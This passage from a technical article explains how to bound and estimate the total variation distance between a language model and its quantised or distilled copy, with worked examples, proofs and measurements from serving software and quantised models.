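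The multilevel technique uses on the order of (n + n²σ²)/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors. The noise has little effect until the horizon n approaches 1/σ², which is about 2,800 tokens for σ = 0.019. The table compares the kinds of access, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. Its last column assumes a horizon of 500, K = 20, an error of 0.05 and a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens.

| A query returns | Queries that are enough | Queries that some pairs require | Example |
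|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | n/ε² | n/ε² | 2 × 10⁵ |
| Noisy probabilities (σ = 0.019) | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | (n + nσ²)/ε² | 2.4 × 10⁵ |
| One sampled token | n²K/ε² | nK/ε² | 2 × 10⁹ |
| One sampled token, with the method of Kumar and colleagues | n³m/ε⁵ | | 6 × 10¹⁹ |

Averaging over more samples doesn't remove systematic error in the computed probabilities. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) shows that if both models' computed probabilities for every trajectory are within a fraction γ of the true ones, the estimate shifts by at most 2γ/(1 − γ). Because γ applies to whole trajectories, it has to cover the error accumulated over all their tokens. A relative error of 0.00001 per token accumulates to about 0.5% over 500 tokens, which shifts the estimate by at most about 0.01. At 0.001 per token, the accumulated error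 could reach 65%, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

### Agents in a shared environment

An agent's trajectory contains observations as well as actions, and nobody knows the probability that a web search returns a particular page or that a test suite fails. Fortunately, these probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio, as they do for tabular policies. Price and colleagues consider only text, but the extension takes one line. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened before observation $o_t$, and let W be the environment's unknown probabilities. The teacher's probability of the whole trajectory is

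$$P(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_n,a_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}W(o_t\mid h_t)\,P(a_t\mid h_t,o_t)$$

The student's probability has the same factors W, so the ratio is

$$\frac{Q(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_n,a_n)}{P(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_n,a_n)}=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{Q(a_t\mid h_t,o_t)}{P(a_t\mid h_t,o_t)}$$

For example, suppose an agent opens a log file, finds an error message and restarts a server. The teacher opens the file with probability 0.9 and, after seeing the message, restarts the server with probability 0.7. The student's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. The chance of finding the message cancels, so the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is 0.48/0.63 = 0.762, and this run contributes 1 − 0.762 = 0.238 to the average.

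The number of runs is the same as for text, so 738 independent runs of the teacher give the distance to within 0.05. The student only assigns probabilities to the teacher's actions in the record of each run and never has to act itself. This helps when runs are expensive or a mistake could do damage. Logs of earlier runs can be used if they contain the exact tokens and the teacher's sampling settings.

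The cancellation requires that the same history leads to the same distribution over the next observation, whichever model is acting. This fails if the student uses a newer version of a tool, or if the environment reacts to something outside the record, such as how fast the model responds. The record must also contain everything the models base their actions on. If an agent keeps private notes that the record leaves out, the probability of its next action depends on information the developer doesn't have. The record can omit the environment's hidden state. For example, the developer doesn't need to know what is in a database that neither model has opened, because the history determines how likely each possible content is, regardless of which model is acting.

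Prompts work the same way as observations. If the developer draws a new prompt for every trajectory, the prompt's probability cancels and the result is the average distance over prompts. An average of 0.05 may hide a distance of 0.5 on one prompt in ten.

### Students with a different tokeniser

The estimator compares the probabilities of the same trajectory under both models. Quantised and fine-tuned students normally use the teacher's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, but a distilled student may come from another model family and split text differently. The two models then have few or no token sequences in common, and the developer has to compare them on texts instead of token sequences.

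The same text can arise from many token sequences. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the word "Tokens", which the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 2 splits into "Tok" and "ens". The model could also write it as "Tok", "en" and "s", and there are 52 possible tokenisations in all. The paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenisations. In a language model, each token's probability depends on how all the earlier text was split. If it depended only on the previous token, running totals would give the sum quickly.

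Geh and colleagues prove that computing the sum over tokenisations exactly is #P-hard. In the proof, each true/false variable of a formula becomes a piece of text that the model can split in different ways, and the number of assignments that satisfy the formula can be calculated from the probability of the text. Finding the most likely tokenisation is also hard, because deciding whether any tokenisation has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete.

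One tokenisation usually accounts for most of a text's probability. Geh and colleagues estimated the total probability across all tokenisations of a text by drawing random ones, and the total was not meaningfully larger than the probability of the standard tokenisation in any of their cases. There are exceptions for individual words. Google's Gemma gives "tongueless" a probability of 0.474 in its standard form and 0.518 when split into "tongue" and "less". For another rare word, the standard tokenisation has only 0.0004 of the total. Models also produce non-standard tokenisations more often as their output gets longer, particularly in code and in languages other than English.

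This pattern isn't a guarantee, but a developer can get a valid upper bound without computing the sum. The teacher writes complete answers, and the developer checks whether each one uses the teacher's standard tokenisation. Any answer that doesn't gets a term of 1. For the others, the developer splits the text in the student's standard way and computes the term from the two probabilities as usual. The student's true probability for the text is at least as high as the one used, so the calculation never understates the shortfall. Counting each non-standard answer as 1 covers the rest of the teacher's probability.

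All terms still lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies as before. However, the bound can't be lower than the share of the teacher's answers that have a non-standard tokenisation. If this share is 3%, the bound is at least 0.03 even for a perfect student. The answers have to be complete because a horizon of 500 tokens would cut the two models' texts at different places.

### When only the final answer counts

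Many models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and a user may see only the answer. The relevant distance is then between the two models' distributions over answers, but the probability of an answer is a sum over all the traces that could lead to it. For hidden Markov chains, keeping a running total for each state makes such sums quick to compute, but a reasoning model has a separate state for every trace, so there are too many totals to keep.

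If the answer is one of a few options, the developer can count how often each model gives each option. Counting can fail for longer answers, such as programs, because the same answer may never come up twice. The developer could instead sample many new traces from a model for the same prompt and average the probability of the answer after each trace. This estimate is correct on average, but the exact answer has a negligible probability after nearly every new trace, so the estimate depends on rare traces that a sample is likely to miss.

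An example from number theory shows that even the roughest estimate can be difficult. Suppose each model picks a random number r in its reasoning. The teacher answers with the remainder of r² after division by a fixed number N, and the student with the remainder of y·r², where y is also fixed. For N = 15, let r be one of the eight numbers below 15 that share no factor with it: 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14. The teacher's answer is then 1 or 4, each with probability ½. With y = 4, the student's answer is also 1 or 4 with equal probability, so the distance between the answer distributions is 0. With y = 2, the student's answer is 2 or 8, so the distance is 1.

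When N is the product of two very large primes, nobody knows a fast method for ordinary computers that always tells these two cases apart, and some cryptography relies on that. Running the models doesn't help, because their answers almost never repeat.

*A Complete Problem for Statistical Zero Knowledge* (Sahai and Vadhan, 2003) proves the hardness result for circuits mentioned earlier, which covers problems like this one. Sampling from a circuit with random inputs is easy, but the probability of a given output depends on how many of the possible inputs produce it. Deciding whether the output distributions of two such circuits are close together or far apart is as hard as any problem in statistical zero knowledge. This class, which includes the number-theory problem, contains the yes/no problems in which someone who knows that the answer is yes can convince a sceptic of it while revealing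 almost nothing else.

The size of the gap between the limits for "close" and "far" makes little difference. Sahai and Vadhan found a way to turn two circuits into a new pair whose distance is almost 0 if the original distance was small and almost 1 if it was large. *Statistical Difference Beyond the Polarizing Regime* (Berman, Degwekar and colleagues, 2019) reports that this is known to work whenever the limit for "close" is below the square of the limit for "far". Limits of 0.4 and 0.7 qualify, since 0.7² = 0.49, but limits of 0.5 and 0.7 don't. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5 without any calculation, but a method with a guaranteed additive error of 0.49 could tell a distance near 0 from a distance near 1, so it would solve every problem in the class.

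A reasoning model can imitate such a circuit. It writes random bits, works out the circuit's intermediate values one token at a time, and gives the circuit's output as its final answer. Every next-token probability is 0, ½ or 1, so the probability of a full trajectory is easy to compute. Estimating the distance is hard only because the trace is hidden. Distillation is unlikely to produce pairs of models like these, but the result rules out an efficient method that works for all reasoning models, unless every problem in statistical zero knowledge can be solved efficiently.

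The distance over full trajectories is still an upper bound on the distance between the answers, because any event that concerns only the answer is also an event about the full trajectory. The developer can estimate this upper bound with 738 trajectories, as before. But in the example with N = 15 and y = 4, the two models always give different answers for the same r, so the distance over full trajectories is 1 although the distance between the answers is 0.

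Less artificial pairs have the same problem. If two models reason for 500 letters like the A/B pair and then always give the same answer, the distance between their full outputs is still 0.976. A reasoning trace is often much longer than the answer that follows it, so the bound may mostly reflect differences in wording that the user never sees.

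## Bounding the trajectory distance from per-token differences

The sampling estimator gives one number for one horizon, which doesn't show where in an answer the two models differ. Developers often have more detailed data from comparing the models' next-token distributions at each prefix. Adding up these per-token differences gives an upper bound on the distance over the whole trajectory.

The per-token distance at a prefix is the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions there:

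$$d(x_{<t})=\tfrac12\sum_{a}\big|P(a\mid x_{<t})-Q(a\mid x_{<t})\big|$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, so one evaluation of each model is enough. In the A/B example, the per-token distance is 0.1 at every prefix.

### Swapping the models one token at a time

Suppose the teacher writes the first t tokens of an answer and the student writes the rest. With t = 0 the whole answer comes from the student, and with t = n it comes from the teacher. Raising t by one changes who writes a single token. The teacher writes the prefix before that token either way, and the student continues after it either way. The change therefore moves the distribution by exactly the per-token distance at that position, averaged over the teacher's prefixes. By the triangle inequality, the distance between student and teacher is at most the sum of these n small moves:

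$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\big[d(x_{<t})\big]$$

Sun and Meel (2026) use this kind of sum in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* to bound the error of a program that forces a language model's output to match a pattern. The program approximates a quantity it needs at every token. They prove that, with high probability, its output distribution is within nε of the distribution the program approximates, where ε is a tolerance the user chooses.

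The student can also generate the prefixes instead of the teacher. Total variation distance is the same in both directions, so either sum is a valid bound. For an agent, the sum needs to include only the tokens the agent writes, because both models share the same environment and it adds no difference. If tool output makes up 90% of a 100,000-token trajectory, the sum has 10,000 terms.

To estimate the sum, a developer samples answers from the teacher and adds up the per-token distances along each one. This takes the same model runs as the sampling estimator but gives a weaker guarantee. Over 500 tokens, the sum for a single answer can lie anywhere between 0 and 500 instead of between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 500² = 250,000 times as many answers for the same error. Real sums probably vary much less, but the developer would have to justify a smaller range in the certificate.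 A developer who can run both models and read their probabilities should therefore certify the distance directly. Per-token bounds are more useful when only per-token logs exist, or when the differences can be bounded without sampling.

The same data can also show that two models are far apart. By the triangle inequality, the trajectory distance is at least half the average per-token distance at any one position. If that average is 0.2 at the fortieth token, the distance over the whole answer is at least 0.1.

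### A limit that holds at every prefix

A different bound applies if the per-token distance is at most d at every prefix that can occur, however rare. The step-by-step coupling from the A/B example then makes the next tokens agree with probability at least 1 − d, as long as the two trajectories have agreed so far. They agree for all n tokens with probability at least (1 − d)ⁿ, and therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le 1-(1-d)^n\le nd$$

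| Per-token limit d | Bound at 500 tokens | Bound at 4,000 tokens | Bound at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.394 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.049 | 0.330 | 1.000 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.00025 | 0.002 | 0.049 |

To keep the bound at 0.05, d has to be about 0.0001 for a 500-token answer and about 0.0000005 for a 100,000-token agent run.

These limits are strict, but no formula that uses only d and n can give a tighter bound. Suppose the student behaves like the teacher except that at every step it has probability d of emitting a token the teacher never emits. The student's answer contains this token with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ and the teacher's never does, so the distance equals the bound. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the bound for labelled Markov chains and use a similar chain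 to show that it cannot be improved.

In a labelled chain, the states of the two models first have to be matched. Bian and Abate match two states if they have the same label and, whenever either moves into a set of states with probability p, the other moves into states matched with that set with probability at least p − d. For a language model this is simple, since each prefix matches itself. For a finite chain with s states, a known algorithm finds the matching in time proportional to s⁷, or about 10¹⁴ operations for 100 states.

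A looser definition of matching makes the bound false. Suppose 101 states are in a row, where the first never leads to a failure, the last always does, and the failure probability rises by 0.01 from each state to the next. Some published definitions compare only the probabilities of moving into whole groups of linked states, and all 101 states form one group because each matches its neighbours to within 0.01. A teacher that moves to the first state and a student that moves to the last then count as matched, although the student always fails and the teacher never does. The definition Banse and colleagues give when restating the bound appears to have this weakness, so a developer should check the stricter condition.

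Hidden states can also make a correct bound very loose. Suppose both models emit "a, a, b" or "a, a, c" with equal probability, but the student's hidden state determines the choice between b and c one step before the teacher's does. The trajectory distance is 0, but even the best possible matching has d = 0.5, so the bound over two moves is 0.75.

When a finite model approximates a continuous system, the bound limits the abstraction error. Bian and Abate illustrate this with a weather model in which the chance of rain depends on humidity. They divide humidity into 1,000 intervals and compute a probability of 0.365437 that the next three days include two rainy days in a row. The exact value is 0.365845, so the error is about 0.0004. Their theorem gives an error bound of 0.006 for this grid, although the paper states a margin of 0.003.

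### Bounds from the KL divergence

KL divergence adds up exactly along a trajectory, so a developer can sum the per-token values first and convert the total once at the end. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, compares the two standard conversions, Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$$

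The proof of Pinsker's inequality uses the event whose probability differs most between the two models. If its probabilities are p and q, then |p − q| is the total variation distance, TV. Two coins with these biases have a KL divergence of at least 2(p − q)², which equals 2 TV². Recording only whether the event happened can't increase the divergence, so the KL divergence between the full trajectories is also at least 2 TV².

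The proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality uses the overlap between the models, which is the sum over all x of the smaller of P(x) and Q(x). This sum equals 1 − TV. The sum of the larger of the two probabilities is 1 + TV, so the product of the two sums is 1 − TV². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at least the square of Σ√(P(x)Q(x)), and by Jensen's inequality, that square is at least e^(−KL). Rearranging 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL) gives the bound.

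Pinsker's inequality gives a smaller bound than the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality when the KL divergence is below about 1.59 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Above 2 nats, Pinsker's bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 whenever the divergence is finite, and Canonne shows that it is never more than √2 times Pinsker's.

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 1.58, which is uninformative because that distance never exceeds 1. Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.997, which proves that the models overlap but is too weak to be useful in a certificate. For Pinsker's inequality to give a bound of 0.05, the total divergence must be at most 0.005 nats, or 0.00001 per token over 500 tokens and 0.00000005 per token over 100,000.

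### How loose the bounds are

In the A/B example, every bound can be compared with the true distance.

| Horizon | True distance | Sum of per-token distances | 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.142 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.3 | 0.271 | 0.175 | 0.244 |
| 10 | 0.256 | 1 | 0.651 | 0.319 | 0.430 |
| 100 | 0.685 | 10 | 0.99997 | 1.01 | 0.933 |
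| 500 | 0.976 | 50 | 1.000 | 2.26 | 0.99998 |

At ten steps, Pinsker's bound is about a quarter too high, while the sum of per-token distances gives no information. The sum counts every small difference as a separate chance for the trajectories to diverge. In this example, the student leans only slightly towards A at every step, and any single trajectory contains weak evidence in both directions, which partly cancels.

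The contrast is larger when the bias is small. For example, two students might each have a per-token distance of 0.001 from their teachers and a horizon of 500. One emits A with probability 0.501 instead of its teacher's 0.5. The other has a 0.001 chance at every step of emitting a token that its teacher never emits.

| Student | True distance | 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ | Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans slightly towards A | 0.018 | 0.394 | 0.022 |
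| Sometimes emits a forbidden token | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.500 |

These students have identical per-token distances, yet one trajectory distance is about 22 times the other. Pinsker's inequality can separate the two cases because the KL divergence per token, computed on the teacher's trajectories, is about 0.000002 for the slight lean and 0.001 for the forbidden token. The divergence for the forbidden token is infinite when computed on the student's trajectories instead.

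In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly describe Pinsker's inequality as loose when the models differ on only a few tokens. They therefore compute bounds from both measures and take the smallest. A developer can do the same, provided the certificate accounts for the chance of error in every estimate it uses.

Differences between real models may also be concentrated at a few positions. If an answer has five tokens with a per-token distance of 0.01 and 495 with none, the distances sum to 0.05. The bound based on the worst prefix is 0.993, because it assumes a distance of 0.01 at all 500 tokens. Averages along sampled text are therefore much more promising than worst-case limits, as long as the text comes from the right source.

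### Whose prefixes count

The summation bound averages over prefixes sampled from one of the two models, as does the chain rule for KL divergence. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) applies the chain rule directly. It samples strings from the first model and adds up the KL divergences between the two models' full next-token distributions at each position. The common alternative uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens and can give a negative estimate. Both estimators are correct on average, but the chain-rule estimator is never negative and never has higher variance. The paper tests it on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning for positive film reviews.

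Many comparisons use a fixed collection of text instead, because scoring every model on the same documents is convenient. For example, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) scores 1,018 models on 10,000 text fragments and converts the scores into approximate KL divergences. No model has to generate anything, so adding another model to the map requires only one pass over the text. The conversion assumes that both models closely approximate the distribution the fragments came from, which may be reasonable for a map of model families, but a certificate can't depend on that assumption.

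Without this assumption, an average over a fixed corpus does not bound the trajectory distance. Suppose the teacher and student both begin half their answers with a greeting that never occurs in the corpus. After the greeting, the teacher always answers the question and the student always refuses. The two models agree perfectly on every prefix in the corpus, so the measured difference is zero, but the trajectory distance is 0.5.

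Using text from the teacher avoids this problem. As with the sampling estimator, it reveals even failures that only the student has, because the per-token distance compares complete next-token distributions.

An average along the teacher's text doesn't bound the divergence at the worst prefix. Li and colleagues prove this with two models that have a divergence of 1 nat at a prefix that occurs with probability p and are identical everywhere else. The total divergence is p, which can be as small as we like, but the divergence at that prefix remains 1. This hardly matters for a certificate about ordinary prompts, because the bad prefix is rare. But if users can choose the prefix, an attacker who finds the bad one can start every conversation there, and the average over the original prompts no longer applies.

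### Compounding errors

Researchers in imitation learning had studied the same problem for robots and game-playing programs. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell analysed a learner that copies an expert's actions. If the learner makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because a single mistake can take it into situations it never saw in training, where it may keep making mistakes until the end.

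This quadratic growth is consistent with the linear bound nd on the trajectory distance. The chance that the learner leaves the expert's path is at most Tε, and a learner that leaves it can make up to T bad moves. With ε = 0.001 and 500 steps, a learner that recovers immediately from every mistake makes 0.5 bad moves on average, while one that never recovers makes about 107. If a certificate counts each run as a success or a failure, bounding the chance of leaving the path is enough. If harm adds up within a run, as when an agent deletes files, the developer also has to multiply that chance by the largest harm possible in one run.

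The usual remedy is to train the learner in the situations it reaches itself, asking the expert what it would have done there. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that plain imitation works better than previously thought if it maximises the probability of the expert's whole trajectories, which is how developers normally train language models on text. They bound a distance closely related to the total variation distance over complete trajectories, instead of adding up errors step by step. If the total reward of a run stays within a fixed range and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, the number of demonstrations it needs does not have to grow with the horizon.

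This result weakens the argument that imitation must fail over long horizons, but it doesn't certify a compressed model. Its main guarantee assumes that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. A student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters usually has no such setting, and more training text can't remove the remaining difference. A quantised student may get no further training, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it.

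### Distillation on the student's own text

Distillation can use the same remedy. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each prefix, and training reduces the difference between the student's and teacher's next-token distributions. If the loss is the KL divergence from student to teacher, its expected sum over the answer equals the trajectory divergence KL(Q‖P). The developer can use this expected sum directly in Pinsker's inequality if they measure it on fresh prompts with the final version of the student.

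The method gives good task results. The Qwen3 technical report (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after distillation on text from its teachers. Further distillation on the student's own text raised the score to 74.4%. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6% and took about ten times as much computing time. These scores show that the student became better at mathematics, but they don't measure its trajectory distance from the teacher, because a student can solve the same problems as its teacher in very different words.

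Reinforcement learning has a related difficulty because the software that generates the training text often computes slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the model. The classical bound on the resulting error grows with the square of the answer's length. Li and colleagues calculate that for 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at every prefix, this bound is 1,677 when the largest possible reward is 1. Their best bound for the same setting is much smaller, at 8.2, or 4.1 with additional measurements of total variation distance, but both values are still above 1.

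The trajectory distance is easier to bound than this training error. With the same limit of 0.0001 nats per token, applying Pinsker's inequality to the whole sequence of 4,096 tokens bounds the distance by 0.45. Applying it to each token separately gives a distance of at most 0.007 per token, and adding these up would give a bound of 29.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound on training progress from the expected sum of per-token distances along one model's own answers, the same quantity used in the summation bound. The paper recommends this bound over one based on the worst prefix because it is tighter for long answers. This bound is also more practical for a compressed model, unless the certificate has to hold for prompts that an attacker selects.

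### Proving a limit for every prefix

Sampling can't establish a limit on the per-token difference that holds at every prefix. With the Qwen vocabulary there are about 10²⁵⁸⁵ prefixes of 499 tokens, and a dangerous one may never appear in a test. A proof has to cover whole ranges of inputs at once, which is the aim of formal equivalence checking for neural networks.

The basic technique passes a range of inputs through both networks and tracks the largest possible difference at each neuron. Suppose a neuron in the teacher computes 2x, rounding changes it to 1.9x in the student, and x is between 0 and 10. If a checker analyses the networks separately, it gets output ranges of 0 to 20 and 0 to 19, so the difference could be as large as 20. If it tracks the difference directly, it gets 0.1x, which is at most 1. When the ranges become too wide to prove anything, the checker splits the inputs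 into smaller regions and repeats the analysis on each.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang used this approach in their tool ReluDiff (2020) to compare networks that had 32-bit weights with copies that had 16-bit weights. Their test cases included aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons and digit classifiers with up to about 4,000. Language models have billions of parameters, and their attention layers multiply uncertain quantities, which makes the ranges grow quickly. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an equivalence proof for a full-size language model and its quantised copy.

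Numerical precision is also an obstacle. A language model's last layer outputs a score for each token, called a logit, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. If every logit of the student is within η of the teacher's, the per-token distance at the standard temperature of 1 is at most tanh(η/2), or about η/2. Proving a bound of 0.05 on the trajectory distance over 500 tokens therefore requires the logits to agree to within about 0.0002. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a single logit in this range rounds differently in the two models, this method of proof fails, although the actual per-token distance may be tiny.

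In some deployments, the per-token distance has no small worst-case limit. When a system always picks the most likely token, the distance is 1 at any prefix where rounding changes which token is most likely. The outputs of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, can also change abruptly. Li and colleagues explain that tiny numerical differences can change which parts the model uses, giving the example of a token whose probability is 0.9 in one system and 0.001 in the other. The per-token distance at that prefix is at least 0.899, and a worst-case bound would apply that distance to all 500 tokens.

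A developer can instead keep the teacher available and enforce a limit on the per-token distance while the student is running. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them in one pass. The standard acceptance rule reproduces the large model's distribution exactly, apart from numerical error. Looser rules accept more proposals and save more computation. If such a rule kept the per-token distance below 0.0001 at every prefix, the bound of 0.05 over 500 tokens would hold for any prompt, including one an attacker chose. The developer would still have to run the teacher, which removes much of the reason for compressing it.

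## How far apart real models are

Two copies of a model with identical weights can be more than 0.5 apart over a 500-token answer. Price and colleagues found this when they ran Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that companies use to serve language models. Each program generated 512 stories from the prompt "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint," sampling at temperature 1 from the 20 most likely tokens. The researchers blocked the token that ends a text, so every story had exactly 500 tokens.

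The estimated distance was 0.586. With 1,024 trajectories, Hoeffding's inequality places the estimate within about 0.04 of the true value with 95% confidence, if the recorded probabilities are right. At that distance, the best possible judge, shown one story, would correctly name the program that wrote it 79% of the time.

About half of the distance, 0.29, comes from tokens that one program keeps and the other drops. Both keep the 20 most likely tokens, but tiny numerical differences affect which token ranks twentieth. A story that contains a token the other program dropped counts as 1 in the average.

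The rest of the distance builds up from tokens that both programs keep. On this prompt, the two log-probabilities of such a token typically differ by 0.051, or about 5% of the probability. If these differences were independent, the log-likelihood ratio of a 500-token story would have a standard deviation of about 1.14, which by itself corresponds to a distance of about 0.43. This roughly agrees with another run in which both programs sampled from the top 100 tokens, where the estimate fell to 0.45 and only 0.06 of it came from excluded tokens. When both sampled from the top 5, the estimate rose to 0.86, of which 0.73 came from excluded tokens.

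The distance also depends on the prompt, and over six prompts it ranged from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story. The model's next token is more predictable in code (the sampled tokens had an average probability of 0.70, compared with 0.54 in the story), and the two programs differ less on tokens whose probability is close to 1.

A separate run with 2,000-token stories gave a distance of 0.541 at 500 tokens and about 0.68 at full length, but part of the 0.68 is measurement error. The stories no longer fitted into memory together, so SGLang grouped them differently when scoring them than when writing them. As a result, it gave probability zero to 52% of its own stories.

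### Where the measurement can go wrong

Changing the batch size used for scoring can change the measured distance considerably. Price and colleagues kept the original stories, which each program had written in one batch of 512, and scored them again in other batch sizes. The estimate was 0.363 with batches of 256 and 0.423 with batches of 1,024. Because the stories still came from batches of 512, these estimates don't measure the distance between the two programs at the new sizes. That would require generating new stories at each size. The lower estimates matter for certification because they show that scoring under the wrong conditions can make two models look much closer than they are.

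Random noise in the probabilities has the opposite effect. Price and colleagues tested the remedy, averaging repeated readings, on several implementations of attention (the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens). They compared an automatic setting with an implementation called cuDNN, and a plain "math" version with one called FlashAttention-2. They could not tell the two pairs apart from single readings. As they averaged more readings, the estimate for the automatic setting and cuDNN fell to the level found when an implementation is compared with itself, which is correct because the automatic setting calls cuDNN. The estimate for "math" and FlashAttention-2 levelled off above zero, so that difference is real.

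The amount of noise depends on the setup. With batches of 512, repeated readings of a token's probability varied by about 0.03%. With batches of 256, vLLM's readings varied by 1.9%, while SGLang's were identical. A developer therefore has to measure the noise on a small sample before deciding how many readings to average.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that every measurement shares. SGLang and vLLM each have a function that scores a complete text in one call, and most people would probably use it. It gave probability zero to 37% of the stories SGLang had just written and 0.6% of vLLM's. The function runs a different calculation from the one that generates text, and using it lowered the estimated distance from 0.586 to 0.550.

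Price and colleagues avoided this by replaying each story. The program generates text as usual, but at every step the researchers record its probabilities and then force it to continue with the story's actual next token. Under replay, neither program gave probability zero to its own stories. Any developer can run this check. If a model appears to give probability zero to its own output, the scoring is faulty.

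### Estimating the KL divergence

Excluded tokens make the KL divergence between the two programs infinite, so it can't be used to determine whether they are 0.45 or 0.86 apart. Storing only the most likely tokens to save disk space can cause the same problem. If a token on the teacher's list is missing from the student's, the divergence is infinite unless the software assigns that token a minimum log-probability. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) reports that the full distribution for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B takes about 485 kilobytes per position, while the top 60 tokens take 480 bytes.

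The result then depends on that minimum. For example, if the teacher gives the missing token a probability of 0.001, the token adds 0.013 nats when the minimum is −20 and 0.043 nats when it is −50. Its effect on the total variation distance is at most 0.001 in either case.

Amini and colleagues point out that averaging the log-likelihood ratio over trajectories sampled from the teacher can give a negative estimate even when the divergence is finite. In the A/B example at three steps, the true divergence is 0.0612, but the log-likelihood ratio is −0.547 for the trajectory AAA and 0.669 for BBB.

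Software for reinforcement learning often uses a correction that Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds a term to each log-likelihood ratio, equal to the student's probability divided by the teacher's, minus 1. This term is zero on average. With the correction, AAA and BBB both give 0.181. The corrected values are never negative, but the added term can be very large for a trajectory that the teacher rarely generates, so the correction can make the estimate less stable. The chain-rule estimator gives exactly 0.0612 for every trajectory in this example.

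None of these estimates is enough by itself for a certificate. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to values within a fixed range, but a log-likelihood ratio has no upper limit. A rare trajectory that the sample missed could raise the true divergence by any amount.

### Quantised models

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements for compressed models, covering 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For copies made by plain rounding of the weights, the median KL divergence per token was 0.0009 nats at 8 bits, 0.108 at 4 bits and 0.340 at 3 bits.

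The table converts these medians into trajectory distances. The conversions are not in Felicio's paper. Each bound is the smaller of the Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber bounds. The estimates assume that many small, independent differences add up, so that the log-likelihood ratio is roughly normally distributed and

$$\mathrm{TV}\approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}\right)-1$$

For the A/B pair at 100 steps, this formula gives 0.688, and the true distance is 0.685.

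| Bits per weight | KL per token | Bound at 50 tokens | Estimate at 50 tokens | Bound at 500 tokens | Estimate at 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0009 | 0.150 | 0.12 | 0.474 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.108 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.340 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The bounds are not certificates because a valid bound needs prefixes sampled from the teacher, and Felicio measured the divergence along text the teacher wrote by always choosing the most likely token, or along existing documents. The figures are also medians, and individual 4-bit copies had divergences as high as 0.75.

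Even so, the differences between the rows are too large for these details to matter much. An 8-bit copy is about as far from its original as vLLM is from SGLang if we ignore excluded tokens, since a typical difference of 0.051 in log-probability corresponds to about 0.0013 nats per token. A 4-bit copy is easy to tell from its original after a paragraph. A developer could estimate the distance between them with a few hundred trajectories, but the estimate would be close to 1, which is too large to be useful in a certificate.

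Developers can reduce the damage from rounding through quantisation-aware training, which trains the model to work well with rounded weights. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Felicio found that this cut the 4-bit version's divergence to between 29% and 57% of what ordinary rounding causes. If the median 4-bit copy's divergence fell to 29% of its original value, it would still be about 16 nats over 500 tokens, and the estimated distance would be 0.995.

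*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports similar divergences of 0.1 to 1 nat for 4-bit and 3-bit models. It also reports that when the software library PyTorch averages the divergence in 16-bit arithmetic, one common setting returns exactly 0 for the paper's two 8-bit models. A developer who converted that number would wrongly conclude that student and teacher are identical.

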